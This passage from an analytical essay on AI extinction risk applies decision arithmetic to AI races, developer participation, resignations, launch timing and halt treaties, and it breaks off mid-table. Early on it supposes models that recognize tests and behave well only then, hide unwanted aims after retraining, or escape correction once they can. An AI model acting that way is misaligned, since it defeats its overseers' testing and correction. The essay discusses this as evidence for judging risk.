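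As models improve, they may get better at recognizing tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice they are being tested more often than researchers realize, which would make good results less informative. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model that doesn't recognize the test passes 10% of the time. A pass then divides the odds of misalignment by 9.5. If the misaligned model recognizes the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 55% of the time, and a pass divides the odds by only about 1.7.

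Anthropic's report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. If they do, even a test that no model can recognize as a test will give little warning about the next generation of models.

### What would be strong evidence

For an observation to count strongly, one side has to expect it much more than the other. Further cases of cheating won't do, because by now nearly everyone expects them. These would be more informative:

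| Observation before superintelligence exists | Which way it counts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| With full safeguards on, models from several companies keep developing the same unwanted aims, and retraining only teaches them to hide these | For near-certainty | Ordinary repairs would be failing for different teams using different methods |
| Alignment methods that worked for years stop working abruptly in more capable models, more than once | For | Experience with weak systems wouldn't carry over to strong ones |
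| Models behave well until they have a real chance to escape correction, and then take it | For | Good results in tests would say little about behavior with real power |
| Researchers predict how a new model will act when it thinks nobody is watching, and are right for several generations | Against | People would understand what training produces |
| Independent teams reliably find hidden goals that others have deliberately trained into models more capable than the teams' own tools | Against | Misaligned models would find it hard to wait undetected |
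| Serious misbehavior becomes rarer as models become more capable, even without extra safeguards | Against | Training would be getting closer to its intended target |

Suppose someone who is 97% sure of extinction gives researchers a 5% chance of making those predictions correctly for several generations, while someone who expects superintelligence to go well gives them 50%. If the researchers succeed, the likelihood ratio is 5% to 50%, or 0.1, and the first person's credence in extinction should fall from 97% to about 76%. If they fail, the ratio is 95% to 50%, or 1.9, and that credence should rise to about 98%. Both people would have to write down their numbers before the experiment, because it is very easy to decide afterwards that one expected the result.

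## Whether one developer's taking part changes the risk

Some of the people building advanced AI think it could kill everyone, and outsiders often ask why they don't stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher whose students often ask this once they grasp the argument for extinction, sums up the usual answer as "if we don't build it, then they will."

Developers may argue that their taking part makes no difference, because the danger is the same whoever builds the AI, or that the danger is smaller if they build it themselves. A developer as careless as all the others can make the first argument, but only a more careful one can make the second.

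Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used both arguments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," and added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." That is closer to the safer-hands argument, which Anthropic also applies to countries when it says that democracies must lead in AI.

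Other developers have reasoned similarly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) says that Sam Altman of OpenAI has presented US-led AGI as the only protection against authoritarian versions, and that Elon Musk founded xAI to counter what he saw as his competitors' misaligned AI.

### Why the loss cancels

The no-difference argument is valid if its premise is true. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join the race, and the risk of extinction is *p* whatever it decides. Call the value it places on a future in which people survive *V_in* if it joined and *V_out* if it stayed out, and call its loss from extinction *D*. Then:

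value of joining = (1 − *p*) × *V_in* − *p* × *D*

value of staying out = (1 − *p*) × *V_out* − *p* × *D*

The last term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract. Joining is better by (1 − *p*)(*V_in* − *V_out*), which is positive if there is any chance of survival and the developer would, in that case, rather have joined. The size of *D* doesn't matter, because here the developer's choice doesn't change *p*.

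Now suppose that joining does affect the risk and raises it from *p* to *p* + δ. Joining then pays only when:

(1 − *p*)(*V_in* − *V_out*) > δ(*V_in* + *D*)

The left side is the prize, discounted by the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. The right side is the expected loss from the extra danger. With *V_in* at 1 and *V_out* at 0, the prize is worth 1. The table shows the most that joining can add to the risk and still be worthwhile, for two values of *D*.

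| Risk if the developer stays out | Limit on the added risk if *D* = 100 | Limit if *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points | 0.009 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 0.005 points |
| 95% | 0.05 points | 0.0005 points |
| 99% | 0.01 points | 0.0001 points |

So a developer that is 99% sure of doom, and thinks extinction a hundred times as bad as the prize is good, can justify joining only if that adds no more than about 0.01 percentage points to the risk. At every level of risk in the middle column, the limit is about 1% of humanity's remaining chance of survival. The developer therefore can't assume its effect is within the limit just because the risk can rise by only one more percentage point. If joining cuts the chance of survival from 1% to 0.9%, the increase in risk is ten times the limit.

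A developer also can't treat its effect on the risk as zero just because zero is the most likely value. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that joining changes nothing and a 10% chance that joining adds two percentage points to the risk. On average, joining adds 0.2 points, which is acceptable if the risk is 10% but four times the acceptable amount if the risk is 95%.

The near-certainty claim makes the limit especially easy to exceed, because on that view the main way to affect the risk is to affect whether anyone builds superintelligence. Suppose a developer thinks that superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and that there is a 90% chance someone will build it without the developer's help. Its *p* is then 85.5%, and with *D* at 100 its limit is about 0.14 percentage points. The developer exceeds that limit if joining raises the chance that anyone builds superintelligence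 from 90% to 90.2%.

### What staying out would cost

A developer might reply that *V_out* is far below zero, because staying out would hand the future to a dictatorship. Suppose the developer thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as extinction, so that *V_out* is −50, and that joining would reliably prevent it. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the developer could accept up to 45 extra percentage points of risk. If it is 99%, the developer could accept only about half a point, because there is only a 1% chance that anyone survives for the rival to rule. People who use the rivalry with China as a reason to build therefore need to believe that superintelligence has a good chance of leaving people alive.

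Appeals to AI's benefits work less well. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and has written about his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But if one developer has little effect on the danger because other companies would build the same AI nearly as fast, it also has little effect on the benefits, because those companies would find the cures nearly as fast. The remaining effects are that this developer, instead of another, gets the money, status and influence, and that the cures come slightly sooner.

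### Races in which caution loses

Economists and philosophers have studied this situation with simple models of a race. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. In equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another.

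The model doesn't measure how much one more company adds to the danger today. But a developer that joins a race adds another team, so it has reason to doubt that its effect is zero.

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker result in the model he published in 2025 and revised in May 2026. Two players are racing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned and worth *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer the catastrophe, *D*. Their payoffs are:

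leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels, as it did for the single developer. With *I* = 1, *D* = 100, π = 90% and nothing for the follower, leading is better than following if the AGI is worth more than about 1.1. But the leader expects a net gain only if the AGI is worth more than about 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each player deploys to beat the other although it expects a net loss from deploying. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the bottom of the range stays at about 1.1 and the top rises to about 112.

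Tan has assumed that both players care only about their average payoff, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that the catastrophe hurts both equally. He has also assumed that the race is already under way, so that a player who doesn't deploy must expect the other to. That last assumption does much of the work. Suppose the AGI is worth 5, with the other numbers as before:

| | You deploy | You hold back |
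|---|---|---|
| The rival is about to deploy | −6.5 | −10 |
| The rival would hold back if you did | −6.5 | 0 |

A player in the top row should hurry, and one in the bottom row should wait. Tan's argument applies to the top row.

His result also depends on comparing leader and follower at the same moment. In his model, more time for safety research makes alignment more likely. If staying out lets your rival take longer, and that raises π from 90% to 91%, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. The AGI would then have to be worth about 2.2 for racing to be worthwhile, twice as much as before.

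Tan proposes making developers legally liable for unsafe deployment, at up to twice *D* in a race between two. Tan also proposes sharing the prize, for example through windfall clauses, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. With the numbers above, the winner would have to give the follower about 48% of the prize to eliminate the suicide region.

One problem with liability is that nobody can sue after extinction. Tan answers that the threat of a lawsuit still deters a developer, because it can't tell beforehand whether a failure would kill everyone or do smaller harm that a court could punish. That is reasonable if smaller failures are fairly likely, but a developer that was 99% sure of extinction would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

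### Races in which caution can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, working at RAND, a public policy research organization, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. As Tan describes their work, they found that racing is no longer always the better choice once the harm from the shared risk exceeds the advantage of moving first. If both sides are then holding back, neither gains by starting to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

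Tan says that the two models describe different stages, since Abraham and colleagues consider players who are still choosing whether to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the term "trust dilemma" for a contest in which both sides prefer to cooperate but each would rather race than be the only one holding back. Such a contest has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both race. Which one they reach depends largely on what each expects the other to do.

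*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows how much it matters whether each builder adds to the danger. It considers two players who could each let AI improve itself, at a level of risk *r*. Its results follow if, for example, each builder gains 1 and building does *r* units of expected harm to both players. Two builders then do twice the harm of one if the risks add up, but no more harm than one if they don't.

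| Harm (*r*) | Do the risks add up? | What a selfish player should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | Build, and both players gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | Build whatever the other does, though both end up worse off |
| 3/2 | Yes | Don't build, whatever the other does |
| 3/2 | No | Build only if the other will |

In the bottom row, the no-difference argument applies fully, because a second builder adds nothing to the risk. Even there, the argument justifies building only if the other player is going to build. If the other player would hold back, the developer that builds creates all of the risk. So a developer that relies on the argument needs good evidence about what its rivals would do if it stopped.

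Some evidence on this appeared in September 2026. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* repeats a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't want to coordinate. That is how someone in a trust dilemma would talk. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that within days Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call to slow the pace. Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The hopeful models therefore seem to fit the companies better than the governments, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier for a company than carrying one out.

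### Safer hands

If the near-certainty claim is true, it hardly matters which company builds superintelligence first, so a developer that says its own superintelligence would be much safer has to reject the claim. Amodei does, writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and that the right choices can make them very small, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

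A developer could accept the claim of near-certain doom and still make a limited version of the safer-hands argument. It might put the risk at 95% if it builds superintelligence and at 99% if a rival does. Both figures count as near-certain, yet the first gives humanity five times the chance of survival. But staying out would be safer if it created even a 5% chance that nobody built superintelligence, because the overall risk would then be 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%.

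The argument for joining is much stronger at moderate levels of risk. Suppose a careful developer believes the risk is 20% if it wins the race and 40% if its rival wins. If the rival would certainly build the AI anyway, and joining gives the careful developer an even chance of winning, joining cuts the risk from 40% to 30%, which is a strong reason to do it. But if the extra competition makes both developers hurry and adds ten percentage points to each figure, the risk returns to 40%, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out.

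In Tan's model, a player who thinks the rival is more likely to cause a catastrophe has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two AGIs' chances of being aligned. If you think your AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned and your rival's has 80%, the premium is 10 when *D* is 100. That is enough to make you deploy first even if the AGI itself is worth nothing to you. The premium grows with *D*, so people who are more afraid of catastrophe have more reason to hurry.

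Two AGI developers can each believe that the other is less responsible, but they can't both be right. In an open letter to staff at the leading companies, Yoshua Bengio (2026) says that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy this technology morally. An outsider who hears the same claim from several competitors should discount it from all of them, unless one can point to something it does that the others don't.

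### Does one company make no difference?

On almost any view of the AI industry, a leading company has more than a negligible effect on the danger. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, either company could take a good deal of pressure off the other by leaving. Even Amodei wrote that others would build AI "nearly" as fast, which allows for some delay. A short delay could matter if alignment research is progressing quickly, and Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

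A company can also speed up its rivals without meaning to. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorized distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs). Those measures make sense only if a strong model can help competitors catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to stay ahead may create some of the competition it fears.

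A developer can also draw people into building frontier AI. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Some of them would probably have worked for another AI company, but others might have refused to build frontier AI anywhere else. The company's reputation may also reassure the public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news in September, wrote that people often respond to warnings of extinction by asking, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" Some of them will conclude that the builders can't really believe it, and will worry less than they should.

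The same influence can do good. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. He calls this a race to the top. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators as well. OpenAI probably would not have responded so quickly to a small nonprofit. Mowshowitz welcomes these promises but says the companies haven't fully kept them, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that it could set a good example from second place.

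Taking part also affects the chance of an agreement to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support tools for slowing everyone down together. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. A company at the frontier has something to offer in such a negotiation, but each additional company is also another party that has to agree and can cheat.

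Some of these effects raise the risk and others lower it, and nobody knows the net result. Anthropic, for example, may have made the world safer on balance. But a developer can't claim credit for moving the whole industry toward caution and also say that its taking part makes no difference. A developer with enough influence to justify staying has far too much influence to assume that it changes the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

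### Resigning, staying and slowing down

Coxon worked on training new models at Anthropic after working at OpenAI. In his resignation post, reported in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed what is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand it well but believe they must build superintelligence themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He thought trying to solve alignment at such speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available."

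The burden of proof rightly falls on the developer. By the arithmetic above, a developer can justify joining only if it has good grounds for thinking that it adds almost nothing to the risk or reduces it. Being unable to think of a better plan doesn't give it those grounds.

People who stayed at the company didn't dispute the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this resignation, unlike others, drew public support from important staff still at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% within a decade, said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't on track to have one. If he is right, the safer-hands argument depends on Anthropic finding a method later, or being willing to stop if it doesn't.

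Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. His move also shows that leaving a company needn't mean giving up all influence over it, since Amodei gives METR as the example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies.

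On October 8, Bengio urged everyone at the leading companies who prioritizes safety to leave. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, because he thinks neither country is prepared to build it safely.

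The inequality for developers applies to employees too. An engineer whom the company could replace the next morning has a tiny effect on the risk, but someone who leads a training project may have quite a large one. A safety researcher might well lower the risk by staying, especially if their replacement would be less willing to object. If every cautious person took Bengio's advice, the companies would still have their computers and their money, and fewer people inside would argue for stopping. On the other hand, if hundreds left together, the companies might have to slow down, and governments would probably notice. So the best choice for one employee can depend on how many others will make the same one. (Bengio isn't a neutral adviser, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, needs staff. But the people he is trying to persuade have jobs and shares at stake, so they aren't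 neutral either.)

Amodei has tried to slow down without leaving the race. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks, and that as an experiment it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the response of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Using its model, the group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

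The 14-day wait should do more if it lasts. Lifland estimates that applying it throughout the period of rapid improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both their estimates and Lifland's rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement that the gains are modest isn't independent confirmation. All of these delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

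The estimate of two or three days is for postponing one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. It doesn't cover what would happen if Anthropic stopped developing stronger models, so it isn't proof that one company makes no difference. A small delay can also matter more as a signal to competitors than for the time it adds. If they see a leading company give something up for safety, they may become more willing to do the same, though two or three days is unlikely to impress them much.

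Amodei still opposes a general pause. He believes people can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise shows he doesn't fully accept the no-difference argument. Someone who did would carry on even when sure that AI couldn't be made safe, since others would build it anyway. Mowshowitz doesn't see why Amodei expects to notice in time that safety has become impossible. It would help to know in advance what evidence would make the company stop, and who would judge it.

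### A harm that many people cause together

So far *D* has been the developer's own loss, but extinction would kill everybody else too. Tan finds that even players who count their own share of the catastrophe deploy too early, because with two players the total loss is 2*D* and each counts only half of it. Including the rest of humanity makes the gap far larger. For each employee of a company of 8,000, there are about a million people outside it. If the company's own loss is 100 and everyone's life counts equally, *D* should be about 100 million. At a 10% risk of extinction, the most risk the company could justify adding for the sake of its own prize would then be about one chance in a hundred million.

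It could justify more by pointing to benefits for the rest of humanity, but only those that nobody else would have provided.

A developer that added nothing to the risk could still be wrong to build AGI. Suppose two factories each dump enough poison into a river to kill everyone in the town downstream. Either owner could truthfully say that the townspeople would have died anyway, but if that were a good excuse, nobody would be responsible for killing them. Most people would say that both owners are responsible, and that each should have stopped whether or not the other did. An owner who lives in the town and can't influence the other factory still has no selfish reason to stop. Similarly, the no-difference argument can show that building is in a developer's interest, but not that it is morally permissible.

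Someone who judges actions only by their results will see little value in refusing to take part if everybody dies anyway. They could add that if one owner could make the poison less deadly, but only by keeping the factory open, closing it would be self-indulgent. The more thoughtful people at the AI companies believe this about their own work, and it can't be dismissed in principle. But it relies on the safer-hands argument, so they would need to show that their presence lowers the risk. The factory owner also ought to ask the people downstream, who might prefer that both factories close. Coxon complained that a gamble of this kind shouldn't be launched "from a private company's Slack", its staff chat program, where people outside the company have no say.

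## What should be done at different levels of risk

A company can say that its rivals will build superintelligence anyway, but governments acting together could stop all the companies at once. Whether they should do so depends on the risk of extinction and on how much people would gain from a safe superintelligence.

On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a future without superintelligence is worth 1, let a future with a safe superintelligence be worth 1 + *g*. If the risk of extinction is *p*, building superintelligence is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) on average. That beats never building it only if:

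*p* < *g* / (1 + *g*)

If a safe superintelligence would make the future twice as good, *g* is 1 and the limit is 50%. If it would make the future ten times as good, *g* is 9 and the limit is 90%. The rule also shows how large the benefit must be to justify a given risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can favor building if they expect a safe superintelligence to make the future just over 2% better. At a risk of 20%, they would have to expect it to make the future more than 25% better, and at 99%, more than a hundred times as good.

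### When waiting pays

People can also build superintelligence later. Suppose a delay would lower the risk by *d* and cost *k*, measured on the same scale. Building later is then worth (1 − *p* + *d*)(1 + *g*) − *k*, which is better than building now if:

*d*(1 + *g*) > *k*

This result does not depend on the present risk, *p*. If *g* is 9, cutting the risk from 99% to 94% is worth 0.5, and so is cutting it from 20% to 15%. So two governments can agree to wait even if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 40%, as long as they agree on how fast research is lowering it.

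The level of risk still matters in other ways. Nobody can cut a 2% risk by five percentage points. If the risk fell from 99% to 94%, never building would still be better, because a 6% chance of a future worth 10 is worth only 0.6.

### The deaths that delay would allow

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the aging that kill most of them.

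People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years and die mostly in accidents. That is 35 times as long, so *g* is 34 and the limit on the risk is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

The 97% limit is higher than the 95% minimum for the near-certainty claim, so a person could accept that claim at its lower end and still favor building superintelligence. The decision depends on how good the alternative would be as well as on the probability of extinction.

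Bostrom then asks how long to wait if, each year, research lowers the risk by a fixed share and one person in forty dies. If the share is 10%, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18% in the first year. The table gives the best delay for several cases, calculated from his basic formula.

| Risk now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
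| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%, no matter how much higher it started. If it falls by 50% a year, people should wait until it reaches about 3%. But if it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting longer would lose more years of life than it saved. Many readers will take the 69% result as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

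One doubtful assumption is that living 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. Anyone who refuses must think that twice as many years would be less than twice as good. When he allows for this, the best delays get longer, though most remain fairly short.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. This works only if people can recognize the right moment to pause and stop then. MIRI's researchers argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. They also argue that a halt is much harder to enforce once a dangerous system exists, because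 governments then have to control its use as well as its training.

### Future people, consent and who takes the risk

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. The mathematician Haggstrom replies in *Full speed ahead!* that this is very odd for someone whose earlier work helped persuade others to care about the far future. Bostrom had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing extinction risk. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set it aside because of length and might never do it.

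Counting future generations doesn't necessarily change the first rule, since a safe superintelligence might improve their lives by the same proportion as ours. But it makes delay much less serious relative to extinction. If humanity could last for a million years, a ten-year delay would sacrifice very little of that future's value, while extinction would destroy all of it. Waiting would then make sense for as long as a year's research removed more risk than nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers added that year.

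Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI is 20%. Waiting another year improves humanity's chance of survival if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. In Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, waiting would have to lower the risk by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile. Even so, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept higher risks.

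The arithmetic also leaves out consent. Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom's surgery comparison doesn't justify letting a few companies or governments choose for everyone else, because patients choose surgery only for themselves.

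People would also disagree because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose a safe superintelligence would give everyone 20 extra years. An 80-year-old with nine years left could accept a risk of death of up to 69%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left could accept only 25%. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor a shorter delay. This is a serious argument, but the poor might still not want to take the gamble.

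Finally, these rules leave out a future in which AI takes control and people survive. Someone who rates such a future at 0.3, for example, would have to add it as a third outcome with its own probability.

### What a society would pay for safety

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious result than Bostrom. They imagine a planner who could let AI take over the economy, which would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once. Under their preferred assumptions, the planner should let this happen only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If they instead assume that each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, the limit rises to about 45%.

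In the first rule, *g* is about 0.003 in their preferred case and 0.83 in the other. The preferred case caps how much good consumption can do, and people today are already very close to that cap. In that case, even enormous wealth would add almost nothing compared with what extinction would take away.

But the 0.28% limit depends on a figure that is far too high. Working back from the published results shows that Growiec and Prettner assume people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to stay alive. At a hundred times the minimum, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%, and at ten times, about 20%. They also leave out the benefit of longer lives, which provides nearly all of Bostrom's gain, and they agree that including it would favor the gamble.

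They then ask how much consumption a society would give up to remove the risk. To eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction, it would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, even under the assumption that made the planner more willing to gamble. The economy in their example grows so fast that, even after this sacrifice, people would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the society would still give up at least a tenth of its consumption.

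These prices are for complete safety, which nobody can provide. How much governments should spend depends on how much risk the next billion dollars would remove. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation supports the same conclusion, so it doesn't depend on their model.

### Measures worth taking at 2%

US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. Lowering the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% would save an expected 340,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million each, that is worth about $3.4 trillion, even if the government ignores future generations and everyone abroad.

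So 2% is a low risk only compared with the other numbers in this debate. Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, compares it to the whole world riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. Some people dismiss worries about AI as a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to decide how we live. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that even 1% isn't a tiny chance, and that people reason about such chances all the time.

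The writer Richard Hanania complains that experts disagree too widely for their estimates to help an outsider. A comment published with his article argues that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for much the same response, since people should try to make either one hundreds of times smaller. That's right about safety research, outside testing and protecting models from theft, which cost little compared with what is at stake. It is less clearly right about whether to build a superintelligence. If a safe one would make the future 10% better, the highest acceptable risk is about 9%, so the planner should go ahead at 2% and refuse at 17%.

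People who disagree about the odds also agree about some stronger measures. After the philosopher William MacAskill criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a supporter of MIRI's position answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion that followed, MacAskill wrote that it would be extremely valuable for society to be able to slow AI down later, and that he didn't oppose governments monitoring computing power. The supporter said that agreement on points like these mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20% to 50% or much higher.

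"AI as Normal Technology" objects to basing policy on such probabilities, but policymakers don't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 99% to adopt a measure that makes sense at both.

### A halt or many partial measures

MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He favors combining many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI development when AI starts improving itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to AI development above all else. Their different estimates of the risk explain much of this disagreement.

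Suppose a package of safety measures would halve the odds of extinction if people built superintelligence. Compare it with a campaign that has a 10% chance of bringing about a lasting halt and otherwise changes nothing:

| Risk if people build it | Reduction from halving the odds | Reduction from a 10% chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 8.9 points | 2 points |
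| 50% | 16.7 points | 5 points |
| 99% | 1 point | 9.9 points |

At 20%, the partial measures remove more than four times as much risk as the campaign. At 99%, they remove only a tenth as much as the campaign, since halving odds of 99 to 1 leaves them at about 50 to 1. A person who is nearly certain of extinction can therefore support safety research and still think that almost all the effort should go into a halt. MacAskill replies that nobody has shown why the partial measures, including work by early AGIs on alignment, must fall so far short. One reader answered that MacAskill should instead have to show why they would be enough.

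In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that sets out in detail what a halt would involve. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop developing more capable general AI, potentially for decades. Both countries would have to take part, because a US pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

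The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover training runs of a size companies had already reached. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could go on using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

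The coalition would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it necessary, because such research has been cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could match a model trained at the upper limit with a training run too small to need approval.

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would give up useful AI, hurt companies and investors, end the American lead, and create powers that governments could abuse. They still think "only" a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. MacAskill had written that he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and thought a worldwide halt was the only good way to lower it. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, but they don't want their case for the halt to depend on their pessimism.

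A 10% risk can justify a halt if waiting lowers the risk enough and less drastic measures would leave too much of it. If a safe superintelligence would double the value of the future, a halt that removed the whole 10% would be worth up to a fifth of the value of the future without superintelligence. A halt that removed only one percentage point would be worth a tenth as much.

### Being wrong about doom or safety

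Mistaken certainty can lead governments to build too early, to wait when they needn't, or to give up something very good forever. Suppose again that *g* is 9, and that a halt would lose 1 unit of value, as much as the whole future without superintelligence is worth. The table compares a case where the risk is already 2% with one where it is 99% but research during the halt would lower it to 2%.

| Policy | Value if the risk is already 2% | Value if it is 99% until research lowers it |
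|---|---|---|
| Build now | 9.8 | 0.1 |
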